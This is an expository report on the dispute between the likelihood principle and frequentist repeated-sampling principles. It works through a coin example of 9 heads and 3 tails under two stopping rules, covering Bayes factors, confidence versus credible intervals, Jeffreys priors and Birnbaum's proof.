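# The likelihood principle and the repeated-sampling principle in Bayesian and frequentist inference

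## What do likelihood, posterior, confidence and coverage mean?

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about something unknown, such as how well a drug works or how heavy a particle is, from data that chance has affected. The subject has two main schools. Bayesian statisticians describe what they know about the unknown quantity with a probability distribution, which they revise when data arrive. Frequentist statisticians use probability only for things that can repeat, such as flips of a coin, and ask how often a method would go right or wrong if used repeatedly. Cox (2006), in *Principles of Statistical Inference*, says the argument between the two schools is more than 200 years old.

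The two principles differ on where a measure of uncertainty should come from. Under the likelihood principle, a statistician works it out from the observed data alone. Under the repeated-sampling principle, it depends on how the procedure would perform over many repetitions of the study, including results that could have occurred but didn't. The choice often makes little practical difference, but sometimes it leads two people to opposite conclusions from the same data.

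### The model and the likelihood

Someone flips a coin and gets 9 heads and 3 tails. Lindley and Phillips (1976) used these data in *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, and James Berger later used them in his textbook on decision theory. The model assumes that the flips are independent and that the chance of heads, θ, is the same on every flip. It is a family of probability distributions for the data, with one distribution for each θ between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is unknown, and its true value determines which distribution is the true one. All the calculations below depend on this model, so if the flips influence one another, both the Bayesian and the frequentist results are wrong.

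The sampling distribution describes how the results would vary if the study were repeated many times with θ fixed. Writing it down requires knowing the study's plan. If the plan was to flip exactly twelve times, the chance of x heads is C(12, x) θˣ(1−θ)¹²⁻ˣ, where C(12, x) counts the orders in which x heads can fall among twelve flips. A fair coin gives nine heads in 5.4% of repetitions, and a coin with θ = 0.75 does so in 25.8%. For any one θ, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 12 heads add to 1.

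The likelihood function comes from the same formula with the roles swapped. Hold the data at 9 heads and 3 tails and let θ vary. The factor C(12, 9) = 220 does not involve θ, so it can go, which leaves

L(θ) = θ⁹(1−θ)³.

Breheny explains in *Likelihood*, a set of lecture notes, that only the ratios of heights on this curve are meaningful. The curve peaks at θ = 9/12 = 0.75, where its height is 0.00117, and its height at θ = 0.5 is 0.00024. So these data are about 4.8 times as probable if θ is 0.75 as if the coin is fair.

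A likelihood ratio of 4.8 does not mean that 0.75 is 4.8 times as probable as 0.5, because the likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ. The area under it is 1/2860, whereas a distribution would have an area of 1. Rescaling the curve does not solve the problem, because area depends on the scale on which the parameter is measured. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, gave the word "likelihood" its technical sense to keep likelihood and probability apart, insisting that it is "not here used loosely as a synonym of probability". He also admitted that he had blurred them in an earlier paper. He tested the distinction by changing the scale. If the coin is described by an angle φ with sin φ = 2θ − 1, the best-supported coin and every likelihood ratio stay the same, but areas under the curve change. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015), written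 for particle physicists, defines a probability density as a function of the data at a fixed parameter, a likelihood as a function of the parameter at fixed data, and the model as a function of both.

### The posterior and the Bayes factor

To make probability statements about θ itself, a Bayesian needs one more ingredient. The prior is a probability distribution that describes θ before the data come in. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the distribution of θ after the data:

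posterior ∝ prior × likelihood.

A uniform prior gives equal density to every θ from 0 to 1, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. Its density is 2860 θ⁹(1−θ)³, which is the Beta(10, 4) distribution (a Beta(a, b) density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1−θ)ᵇ⁻¹). The posterior mean is 10/14, or 0.714, and the probability that θ is at most one half is 0.046. Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval from 0.46 to 0.91. Given this model, this prior and these data, θ lies in that interval with probability 0.95.

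A posterior requires a prior. Fisher called the uniform prior "extremely arbitrary" because somebody who professes complete ignorance could as well spread probability evenly over his angle φ, which gives a different prior for θ. For the 9 heads and 3 tails, the prior uniform in φ gives a posterior mean of 0.731 and a probability of 0.039 that θ is at most one half, against 0.714 and 0.046 for the prior uniform in θ. These differences are small, but Breheny gives a worse case, the number of mountain lions in some area, where a uniform prior would imply a belief that there may be billions of them.

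Priors can also carry information, and Cox suggests reading some of them as made-up data. A person who has handled many ordinary coins might use a prior proportional to θ²⁰(1−θ)²⁰, as if they had already seen forty flips, half of them heads. The posterior is then proportional to θ²⁹(1−θ)²³, and its mean drops to 0.556, so the twelve actual flips move that person only a little from the prior mean of 0.5.

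Likelihoods and priors can also be used to compare hypotheses. The marginal likelihood, written m(x), is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of two hypotheses' marginal likelihoods. If the coin is exactly fair, θ has only one possible value, so m(x) is simply 0.5¹² = 1/4096. If θ is unknown and has a uniform prior, m(x) is the area under the likelihood, 1/2860. The Bayes factor is 4096/2860, or about 1.43 in favour of the unknown θ, which is weak evidence. The best-fitting value of θ has a likelihood 4.8 times that of a fair coin, but the uniform prior puts two fifths of its weight on values below 0.4, where the data were very improbable, and this lowers the average.

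If the two hypotheses were equally probable before the data, the probability that the coin is fair is now 0.41. This differs from the 0.046 above because the priors differ. The 0.046 is the probability that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, under a prior that gives no probability to θ being exactly 0.5. The prior behind the 0.41 puts half its probability on that exact value. Under the uniform prior, the Bayes factor for θ being above one half rather than below it is about 21. Anyone reporting a Bayes factor should state the hypotheses and priors used.

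### Error rates and coverage

Fisher thought that we can learn nothing from a sample alone about the probability that θ lies between two given values. He wrote that how far we rely on an estimate such as 0.75 must depend on how the count of heads varies from sample to sample. Frequentist methods use this variation to assess reliability. Cox compares them to measuring instruments, which we trust because of how they perform in repeated use.

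A p-value is the probability, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The null hypothesis is the default claim under test, here that the coin is fair. If the plan is to flip the coin exactly twelve times, ten heads has a one-sided p-value of 0.019, the chance that a fair coin gives ten, eleven or twelve heads. The p-value therefore includes results that did not occur, and which results were possible depends on the plan for when to stop flipping. This is why 9 heads and 3 tails have no p-value until that plan is specified.

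A study could use the rule of flipping a coin twelve times and declaring it biased towards heads if ten or more flips land heads. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and this rule commits one in 1.9% of the studies that use it on a fair coin. This error rate is a property of the rule, so it stays the same however the flips land in a particular study. The rule would also fail to detect a coin with θ = 0.75 in 61% of studies.

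Cousins (2020), in *What is the likelihood function*, describes how Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built the theory of such rules in the 1920s and 30s. The tester chooses an acceptable Type I error rate, then rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null passes a cutoff that gives this rate. No other rule with the same rate misses a true alternative less often. For θ = 0.75 against θ = 0.5, the ratio after x heads in twelve flips is 3ˣ/4096. This grows with x, so a cutoff on the ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on the number of heads. Frequentists therefore use the likelihood too, but to set the cutoff they also need the model's probabilities for every result that could have occurred.

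Interval estimates work in a similar way. Neyman set out the general theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). For each candidate θ, we list the head counts that would be surprisingly low or high, allowing each end a probability of at most 2.5%. The interval contains every θ whose list does not include the observed count. With twelve planned flips, the list for θ = 0.5 is 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The observed count of nine is not on it, so 0.5 is in the interval. Repeating this for every candidate gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.95.

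The recipe leaves out the true θ only when the count is on that θ's list, which happens in at most 5% of repetitions. Coverage is the proportion of repetitions, at a fixed θ, in which the interval contains θ. A confidence interval is an interval from a procedure whose coverage is at least the stated level at every θ. Cousins explains that the definition needs "at least" when the data are whole numbers. At θ = 0.75, for example, twelve heads has probability 3.2%, which is too high for the recipe to put it on the list, so the upper end of the list is empty and coverage is 98.6%. Because coverage changes with θ, *Probability and Statistical Inference* defines the confidence level as the smallest coverage over all cases.

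Any procedure for constructing intervals has a coverage, whether or not it was designed with coverage in mind. Breheny forms intervals from the likelihood alone, keeping each θ whose likelihood exceeds 0.15 times the maximum likelihood, and then asks how to interpret that cutoff. One can compute either the interval's posterior probability or its coverage. For the coin with twelve planned flips, three procedures compare as follows.

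| Recipe | Interval after 9 heads, 3 tails | Coverage if θ = 0.5 | Coverage if θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood above 0.15 of its peak | 0.47 to 0.93 | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 0.46 to 0.91 | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.43 to 0.95 | 96.1% | 98.6% |

The credible interval narrowly misses θ = 0.75 twice, ending at 0.749 after six heads and starting at 0.753 after twelve. The Bayesian calculation is still correct, because a credible interval does not guarantee any coverage rate over repetitions at a fixed θ. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) warns more generally that credible intervals are easier to interpret but will not usually contain the true value at the stated rate.

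The opposite mistake is more common. After computing an interval of 0.43 to 0.95, people want to say that θ lies in it with probability 0.95. The definition does not justify this, because the 95% describes the collection of intervals that the procedure produces. In Cox's account, the interval is one of a long run of statements, a known proportion of which are correct, and the statements need not concern the same θ. Cousins also allows the model to differ from one statement to the next. In principle, all the measurements in the particle physicists' standard reference listings could form one run, though he adds that too many of them contradict each other for the ideal to hold in practice. In his *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), he wishes Neyman had called confidence intervals "coverage intervals".

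Statisticians still disagree about whether a frequentist can say anything about a single interval. Neyman held that the interval from 0.43 to 0.95 either contains θ or does not, so the probability that it does is 1 or 0, and nobody knows which. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, finds this too restrictive. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) proposes treating confidence as a prediction. On this view, 95% is a reasonable forecast that this interval has covered θ, and the forecaster may revise it when the interval itself gives a reason to. For example, if a 95% procedure returned the whole range from 0 to 1 for the coin, that interval would be certain to contain θ, so 95% would no longer be a reasonable forecast.

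## What does each principle require, and which methods meet it?

At least two plans could have produced the 9 heads and 3 tails. One person decides to flip the coin twelve times, and another decides to keep flipping until the third tail. Under the twelve-flip plan, the probability of this result is 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³. Under the three-tail plan, the last flip must be a tail and the other two tails can fall among the first eleven flips in 55 ways, so the probability is 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³. The first probability is four times the second at every θ, so the two likelihood functions are proportional. The two principles conflict over whether the two people should draw the same conclusion about the coin.

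### The likelihood principle

The statistician Allan Birnbaum made the likelihood principle famous in a 1962 paper, and Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give a formal version. Take two experiments, E₁ and E₂, whose results depend on the same unknown θ. Suppose that an outcome x of E₁ and an outcome y of E₂ satisfy

f₁(x | θ) = c f₂(y | θ) for every θ,

where c is a positive number that does not depend on θ. Then

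Ev(E₁, x) = Ev(E₂, y).

Ev is the evidence about θ that an experiment and its outcome provide. Berger and Wolpert assume nothing about its form, so it can be an interval, a posterior distribution, a p-value or a combination of these. In the coin example, c is 4, and the principle requires the two people to report the same thing about θ. The principle also implies that the report from any experiment should depend on the experiment and its outcome only through the likelihood function.

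In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, Mayo (2014) phrases the principle a little differently, requiring the two outcomes to be equivalent for any inference about θ. The word "strong" distinguishes this principle from a weaker one, which compares only outcomes of the same experiment. Under the weaker principle, two sequences of twelve flips with nine heads each should lead to the same conclusion, whatever the order of the heads. Frequentists generally accept this because the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information the data carry about θ under the model. In this report, "the likelihood principle" always means the strong version.

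Berger and Wolpert attach several conditions to the likelihood principle. The parameter θ must be the same quantity in both experiments, so the principle does not apply if the two people flipped different coins. The model must be fully specified, with any uncertainty about it included in θ. The choice of experiment must also carry no information about θ. This condition fails if someone chose the three-tail plan because they already suspected that the coin favoured heads.

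The likelihood principle is about what to conclude once the outcome is known, and it does not imply that all experiments are equally good. Berger and Wolpert show this with two experiments that each have three possible outcomes, where θ is either 0 or 1. The probabilities are as follows.

| Experiment and true θ | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁, θ = 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
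| E₁, θ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.855 |
| E₂, θ = 0 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| E₂, θ = 1 | 0.026 | 0.803 | 0.171 |

In both experiments, outcome 1 favours θ = 0 by a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, outcome 2 favours θ = 1 by only 1.1 to 1, and outcome 3 favours θ = 1 by 17.1 to 1. So a given outcome should lead to the same conclusion in either experiment.

As tests, though, the experiments look very different. In E₁, the rule of choosing θ = 0 after outcome 1 and θ = 1 otherwise is wrong 10% of the time when θ is 0 and 9% of the time when θ is 1. In E₂, it is wrong 74% and 2.6% of the time. A frequentist would report very different reliability for the two experiments. Berger and Wolpert agree that E₁ is the better one to run, because E₂ usually produces outcome 2, which tells us almost nothing about θ. But they hold that this advantage no longer matters once somebody has seen outcome 1.

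### The weak and strong repeated-sampling principles

David Cox and David Hinkley's 1974 textbook, *Theoretical Statistics*, sets out a strong and a weak repeated-sampling principle. The strong principle requires us to assess statistical procedures by their behaviour in hypothetical repetitions under the same conditions. Young's *Fundamental Theory of Statistical Inference* describes this as comparing the observed data with datasets from hypothetical repetitions of the experiment that generated them. The weak principle requires us to avoid any procedure that, for some possible value of the parameter θ, would give misleading conclusions in most repetitions.

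Cox later remarked that a method that "in repeated application would mostly give misleading answers is fatally flawed", which Mayo (2023), in *Sir David Cox's Statistical Philosophy and Its Relevance to Today's Statistical Controversies*, calls the weak principle. It is much easier to meet than the strong one. A statistician could use Bayesian methods for everything and check their long-run behaviour only to rule out those that would mostly mislead.

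"Mostly" and "misleading" are both vague. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, turns the frequentist demand into a formula. Suppose that a method gives each candidate θ a score γ(θ | x) after seeing the data x, and that a low score means that θ fits the data badly. Walley requires that

P_θ[γ(θ | X) ≤ δ] ≤ δ

for every θ and every δ from 0 up to some limit. P_θ is the probability when θ is the true value, and X is the data that a repetition might produce. In words, whatever the true value is, the chance that it gets a score of δ or less is at most δ. Walley thinks a limit of 0.1 on δ is enough, because people treat only low scores as evidence against a value.

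For the coin under the twelve-flip plan, we can score each θ by finding the probability of at least as many heads as observed and the probability of at most as many, then doubling the smaller. After nine heads, a fair coin scores 2 × 0.073, or 0.146. It would score 0.05 or less only after 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 or 12 heads, which happens in 3.9% of repetitions, so the requirement holds at θ = 1/2 for δ = 0.05.

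Keeping every θ whose score exceeds 0.05 is Neyman's method, so Walley's formula also produces confidence intervals, including the one from 0.43 to 0.95 for the coin. Walley's requirement is stricter than the weak principle. For example, an interval procedure that claims 95% coverage but covers some θ only 91% of the time violates Walley's requirement, yet it meets the weak principle because it would not mislead in most repetitions.

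### What the principles leave open

Neither principle singles out a method. *Principles for Statistical Inference*, a set of lecture notes, explains that principles like the likelihood principle specify "only what to avoid". Someone who reported θ = 0.5 after every experiment, whatever the data, would obey the likelihood principle. Berger and Wolpert recommend Bayesian analysis as the best way to apply it, but they need arguments beyond the principle itself to support that recommendation.

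Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, points out another gap. The likelihood principle specifies when two outcomes are equivalent evidence. To conclude that nobody should use frequentist methods, we must also assume that a method should never give different answers for equivalent evidence. Neyman and Pearson would not have accepted this assumption, because they justified tests as decision rules that work well in the long run.

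The strong repeated-sampling principle does not settle which long-run property matters. Suppose we want a single estimate of θ from twelve flips. The proportion of heads, X/12, is unbiased, meaning that its average over repetitions equals θ. The posterior mean under a uniform prior, (X + 1)/14, is biased towards one half. If the coin is fair, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.144 for the proportion and 0.124 for the posterior mean. If θ is 0.95, the errors are 0.063 and 0.084. A frequentist who wants an unbiased estimate will choose the proportion, while one who expects θ to be near one half and wants small errors will choose the posterior mean, and both are judging the estimates by their behaviour in repetitions.

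Cox (1978), in *Foundations of Statistical Inference*, concedes that some criteria for choosing between procedures are "rather ad hoc" and sees a serious difficulty when it is unclear which repetitions to consider. In the coin example, repeating the study "under the same conditions" means following the same plan, so the two people consider different sets of repetitions.

### The coin under two plans

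To test whether the coin is fair against the alternative that it favours heads, the twelve-flip person adds up the chances of 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 299/4096 = 0.073.

The three-tail person needs the chance of at least nine heads before the third tail. This happens exactly when the first eleven flips contain no more than two tails, so the p-value is

(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 67/2048 = 0.033.

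At the 5% level, the person who flips until the third tail rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and the person who flips twelve times does not. Their p-values differ because twelve flips can produce at most twelve heads, while flipping until the third tail can produce any number.

| After 9 heads and 3 tails | Twelve-flip plan | Three-tail plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best-supported θ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
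| Posterior probability that θ ≤ 0.5, uniform prior | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 95% credible interval, uniform prior | 0.46 to 0.91 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| One-sided p-value for a fair coin | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.43 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.95 |

Only the lower ends of the confidence intervals differ. The upper end depends on the chance of nine heads or fewer, which under both plans is the chance of at least three tails in the first twelve flips. The lower end depends on the chance of nine heads or more, which differs between the plans.

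P-values, tests and confidence intervals therefore violate the likelihood principle. Not every frequentist calculation does, and Mayo notes that it depends on the question. Comparing two particular values of θ, for example, may involve no conflict. Supporters of the likelihood principle think the differences in the table show a fault in the frequentist methods, while frequentists consider the differences correct because the two plans have different error rates. The disagreement is sharper when the stopping rule depends on the results so far.

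### Which Bayesian methods obey the likelihood principle?

It takes two lines to prove that a posterior obeys the principle if the prior is fixed. Write π(θ) for the prior and suppose that f₁(x | θ) = c f₂(y | θ) for every θ. Then

π(θ | x) = π(θ) f₁(x | θ) / ∫ π(t) f₁(x | t) dt

= π(θ) c f₂(y | θ) / ∫ π(t) c f₂(y | t) dt = π(θ | y).

The constant c appears in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With a uniform prior, both people get the same Beta(10, 4) posterior, so everything they calculate from it is also the same, including credible intervals and the probability that θ is below one half. The Bayes factor is 1.43 under both plans, because the marginal likelihood of each hypothesis is four times as large under the twelve-flip plan as under the three-tail plan.

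The proof assumes that both people use the same prior π(θ), but some Bayesians choose priors that depend on the design. Harold Jeffreys proposed the best-known example. He wanted a prior that would give equivalent results on any scale, which answers Fisher's objection to the uniform prior. His prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data are expected to determine θ. The Fisher information is an average over all the results that the experiment could produce, so the prior depends on the design.

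Each flip of the coin contributes information of 1/(θ(1−θ)). Under the twelve-flip plan, the number of flips is fixed and does not affect the shape of the prior, so Jeffreys' rule gives θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1/2), which is uniform in Fisher's angle φ. Under the three-tail plan, the expected number of flips is 3/(1−θ), which is six for a fair coin and thirty for a coin with θ = 0.9. A coin that favours heads would therefore provide more information, and the prior becomes θ^(−1/2)(1−θ)^(−1), which puts more weight near θ = 1 than the twelve-flip prior does.

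After 9 heads and 3 tails, the posterior is Beta(9.5, 3.5) under the twelve-flip plan and Beta(9.5, 3) under the three-tail plan. The probability that θ is at most one half is 0.039 under the first plan and 0.025 under the second. This gap is smaller than the gap between the p-values, but both arise because the plans differ. Wolpert's lecture notes *Statistical Inference* give a similar example with seven successes and three failures. The corresponding probabilities are 0.102 with ten trials fixed and 0.070 when the experiment stops at the third failure, so two people using a cutoff of 0.10 would reach different conclusions.

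Walley notes that Jeffreys' method violates the frequentist principles as well as the likelihood principle. Many Bayesians who use such priors accept these violations. In a textbook that Mayo quotes, Ghosh and colleagues concede that they have to "live with some violations" of the likelihood principle. They want a prior that does not depend on anybody's opinion, and one way to get it is to use a rule that depends on the experiment's design. By contrast, L. J. Savage, who advocated priors based on personal opinion, held that two outcomes with proportional likelihoods give exactly the same information about θ.

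Personal priors can also depend on the design. Gandenberger explains that statisticians who try to capture an expert's opinion often choose a prior that is mathematically convenient for the sampling distribution, though he thinks this usually has little or no effect on the results. It has no effect in the coin example, because the convenient priors are Beta distributions under both plans.

A prior can also depend on the data. In empirical Bayes methods, statisticians use the data to choose the prior and then apply Bayes' theorem as usual. If they choose the prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood, the constant c has no effect and both people choose the same prior. If they use another estimate that is justified by its sampling distribution, the answer can change with the plan.

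Bayesians depart further from the likelihood principle when they check their models. In a posterior predictive check, a statistician simulates new datasets from the fitted model and looks for ways the real data seem unusual by comparison. The check therefore depends on data that nobody observed, and the plan affects what those data look like. For example, a check on the total number of flips can't reveal anything under the twelve-flip plan, because every simulated dataset also has twelve flips. Under the three-tail plan the total varies, and an unusually large total could cast doubt on the model.

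Casella and Berger say in their textbook that model checks of this kind violate the likelihood principle. Mayo disagrees because the principle takes the model as given, and so does not apply while the model's adequacy is still in question. Gandenberger adds that even Bayesians who make these checks use only the likelihood once they have settled on a model. But the sampling distribution can influence which model they choose, and therefore their conclusions. Mayo's argument thus avoids the violation by narrowing what the principle covers, and the complete analysis may still depend on the design.

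### Estimates and their standard errors

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ that maximizes the likelihood. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change this value, so the estimate obeys the likelihood principle. For the coin, the estimate is 0.75 under both plans.

The estimate's standard error may not obey the likelihood principle, and Birnbaum listed standard errors among the common tools that conflict with it. A standard error is meant to describe how much the estimate varies across repetitions of the study, which depends on the plan. If the coin is fair, the proportion of heads has a standard deviation of 0.144 over repetitions of the twelve-flip plan. Under the three-tail plan it is 0.217, because many studies stop after only three, four or five flips.

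A standard error can also be calculated from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, which avoids the conflict because it uses only the observed likelihood. The sharper the curve, the smaller the standard error. For 9 heads and 3 tails, the curvature is 9/0.75² + 3/0.25² = 64, so the standard error is 1/√64, or 0.125, under both plans. However, interpreting this as the variation in the estimate over repetitions needs a separate argument, which usually relies on a large sample.

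### Which methods meet the repeated-sampling principles?

Frequentist tests and confidence intervals meet the strong repeated-sampling principle because statisticians build them to have a stated long-run property. For example, suppose a measurement X follows a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. The error X − θ then follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever θ is, so it lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of repetitions. Whenever it does, θ lies between X − 1.96 and X + 1.96, so the interval X ± 1.96 has 95% coverage at every θ. Cox calls a quantity such as X − θ a pivot, meaning that its distribution is known and is the same for all θ.

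Exact coverage is usually impossible with counts, but Cox considers this a problem only with very small samples, such as twelve coin flips.

The guarantee holds only if the model is right. Suppose the flips came in identical pairs, so that the twelve flips gave only six independent results. The rule of calling the coin biased after ten or more heads would then reject a fair coin whenever at least five of the six pairs were heads. This happens in 7/64, or 10.9%, of repetitions, compared with 1.9% if all twelve flips were independent.

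The guarantee also depends on the design. Suppose an analyst always flips a coin twelve times but calculates the p-value as if they had planned to stop at the number of tails they observed. The p-value is 0.033 with nine heads and 0.113 with eight, so they would reject at the 5% level after nine or more heads. A fair coin would lead them to reject in 7.3% of studies. An analyst who does not know why data collection ended therefore cannot be sure of the error rate.

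Credible intervals do not guarantee their stated coverage at every value of θ. Walley warns that at some values a 95% credible interval can cover the true value much less than 95% of the time.

### What a Bayesian interval does guarantee

A credible interval does have a long-run property, but it is an average over the prior. Imagine drawing θ from the prior π(θ), then drawing data X from the model with that θ, and finally calculating the 95% credible interval C(X). There are two ways to work out how often the interval contains θ. If we first hold θ fixed, the answer is the coverage at that θ, averaged over the prior:

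P(θ ∈ C(X)) = ∫ coverage(θ) π(θ) dθ.

If we instead hold the data fixed at x, then θ lies in the interval with posterior probability 0.95, by the definition of a credible interval. Averaging this over all possible data gives

P(θ ∈ C(X)) = ∫ 0.95 m(x) dx = 0.95,

because the marginal likelihood m(x) is the overall distribution of the data and its total is 1. Both calculations describe the same probability, so the coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%. This needs a prior with a total probability of 1. Jeffreys' prior for the three-tail plan has infinite area, so we cannot draw θ from it and the result does not apply.

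The average can hide large differences between values of θ. In the earlier example of a measurement X from N(θ, 1), a N(0, 1) prior for θ gives a normal posterior with mean X/2 and variance 1/2, so the estimate lies halfway between the measurement and the prior mean of zero. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives the standard formula for this posterior. The 95% credible interval is X/2 ± 1.39, which is narrower than the confidence interval X ± 1.96.

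X can be written as θ + Z, where Z has a N(0, 1) distribution, so the interval contains θ when Z − θ is between −2.77 and 2.77. Its coverage is therefore close to 100% when θ is 0 and falls as θ moves away from 0.

| True θ | Coverage of X/2 ± 1.39 | Coverage of X ± 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 95% |
| Average over the N(0, 1) prior | 95% | 95% |

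When θ is 3, a typical measurement is also about 3, and a measurement of 3 gives a credible interval from 0.11 to 2.89. This interval misses 3 because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Over repeated measurements at θ = 3, the interval misses the true value 59% of the time, so the procedure violates even the weak repeated-sampling principle.

A Bayesian can reply that values this far from zero rarely occur, since under the prior θ is more than 3 away from zero with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 draws. The strength of this reply depends on where the prior came from. Cox distinguishes priors that describe real frequencies from those that describe personal opinion. If θ varies from study to study and follows the N(0, 1) distribution, the 95% average is a real success rate over those studies. Cox considers this use of priors uncontroversial but relatively rarely possible. If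 the prior is an opinion about a single unknown quantity, the average is how often the interval would succeed if that opinion accurately described the world. The weak principle takes neither kind of prior into account, because it applies at every possible value of θ, however improbable the prior makes it.

The size of the problem depends on how much the prior influences the result. Replacing the N(0, 1) prior with one whose standard deviation is 10 raises the credible interval's coverage at θ = 3 from 41% to 95%. Coverage still falls below 50%, but only when θ is more than about 197 from zero, or almost twenty prior standard deviations.

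## Does the likelihood principle follow from premises that frequentists accept?

Frequentists can resolve the conflict over the coin by rejecting the likelihood principle. Birnbaum's 1962 paper made that harder by offering a proof of the principle from two others, sufficiency and conditionality, that many frequentists find natural. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about what the proof establishes.

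### Sufficiency

The number of heads in twelve flips is a sufficient statistic because, once we know it, the probabilities of the possible orders of heads and tails do not depend on θ. Given nine heads, each of the 220 possible orders has probability 1/220, whether the coin is fair or biased. A person who knew only the number of heads could pick one of the possible orders at random, and over many repetitions the invented records would have the same sampling distribution as the real ones. The order therefore adds no information about θ.

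Under the sufficiency principle, if T is a sufficient statistic for an experiment E, and two outcomes x and x′ of E have T(x) = T(x′), then the outcomes provide the same evidence (Ev(E, x) = Ev(E, x′)).

### Conditionality and Cox's two instruments

In 1958 Cox described a laboratory that chooses between two measuring instruments at random. In Mayo's version, the laboratory flips a fair coin to choose. The precise instrument has a standard deviation of 1, and the imprecise one 1,000.

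Suppose that the coin picks the imprecise instrument, the reading is 2,000, and the null hypothesis is that the true value is 0. The reading is two standard deviations above 0, so the one-sided p-value is 0.023. But if we count the coin toss as part of the study, the p-value is 0.011, because there was a one-in-two chance of using the precise instrument, which would never give a reading of 2,000 or more if the null hypothesis were true. The result then looks twice as significant because of an instrument that nobody used. Cox thought that the other instrument "seems irrelevant to the interpretation of an observation" when we know which instrument produced it.

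The coin toss is an ancillary statistic, since its distribution does not depend on θ. An experiment that picks one of several component experiments by such a random process is a mixture experiment. Write E_mix for the mixture of E₁ and E₂, and (j, x) for the outcome in which the random process picks experiment j and the result is x. The weak conditionality principle is

Ev(E_mix, (j, x)) = Ev(E_j, x).

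A stronger version lets us condition on any ancillary statistic, not just the result of a coin toss. The University of Bath's *Principles for Statistical Inference* points out that statisticians routinely do this. Sample size often depends on chance, yet they usually analyse the data as if they had fixed the size in advance.

Gandenberger defends conditioning on the instrument actually used with a thermometer example. A scientist always uses his own precise thermometer, so he sees no random choice of instrument to account for. But suppose he won it ten years ago in a bet he had a 50% chance of losing, and would otherwise be using a less precise one. If the instruments he might have used are relevant, he must include that bet in today's analysis.

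Conditioning can also reduce the power of a frequentist's test. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, describe a factory that checks whether a production line has drifted from making parts of diameter 1 to making parts of diameter 1.1. Each check uses an old or a new gauge, with probability 1/2 each, depending on which is free. Suppose the old gauge has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the new one 0.02. (The paper gives the new gauge 0.05, but that figure yields detection rates of 44.9% and 45.0%, not the 64.6% and 69.4% it reports.) If the factory runs a 5% test with whichever gauge it has, it detects a drift 63.0% of the time. If it instead allows false alarms 9.6% of the time with the old gauge and 0.4% of the time with the new one, the overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but it detects a drift 68.5% of the time.

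The factory repeats the test and cares about the total cost of its mistakes, so it has good reason not to condition. Lehmann and Romano's textbook on testing, which Mayo quotes, accordingly treats whether to condition as dependent on the context. Cox's advice to condition is for people who want to know what they can learn from one particular measurement, and this is also the setting of Birnbaum's proof.

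### Birnbaum's proof

The proof links any two outcomes with proportional likelihoods through an imaginary mixture experiment. For the coin, E₁ is the plan to flip twelve times and E₂ is the plan to flip until the third tail. The probability of getting 9 heads and 3 tails is 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ under E₁ and 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³ under E₂.

1. Imagine that someone rolls a fair die, follows the twelve-flip plan if the number is even, and follows the three-tail plan if it is odd. In this mixture, the outcome "twelve-flip plan, 9 heads and 3 tails" has probability 110 θ⁹(1−θ)³. The outcome "three-tail plan, 9 heads and 3 tails" has probability 27.5 θ⁹(1−θ)³.

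2. Define a statistic T that records the full outcome, including the plan, with one exception. After 9 heads and 3 tails, T records only those counts and leaves out the plan. T is sufficient, because if we know that it shows 9 heads and 3 tails, the probability that the plan was twelve flips is 110/(110 + 27.5) = 0.8, whatever θ is. By the sufficiency principle, the two outcomes are equivalent evidence in the mixture.

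3. By the weak conditionality principle, the first outcome is equivalent to getting 9 heads in a study that was always going to have twelve flips. For the same reason, the second is equivalent to getting 9 heads in a study that was always going to stop at the third tail.

4. In symbols, with x and y for the result under each plan,

Ev(E₁, x) = Ev(E_mix, (1, x)) = Ev(E_mix, (2, y)) = Ev(E₂, y).

The likelihood principle equates the two ends of this chain. The argument works for any constant ratio of the two likelihoods, which here is 4. If the ratio is c, the probability in step 2 becomes c/(1 + c), which still does not depend on θ.

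The lecture notes from the University of Bath give a version of the argument, due to Birnbaum and Debabrata Basu, that uses a weaker premise than sufficiency. The experimenter chooses the twelve-flip plan with probability 1/5 and the three-tail plan with probability 4/5, so each of the two outcomes has probability 44 θ⁹(1−θ)³. Step 2 then requires only that two outcomes of one experiment are equivalent if they have the same probability at every θ, and so differ only in their labels.

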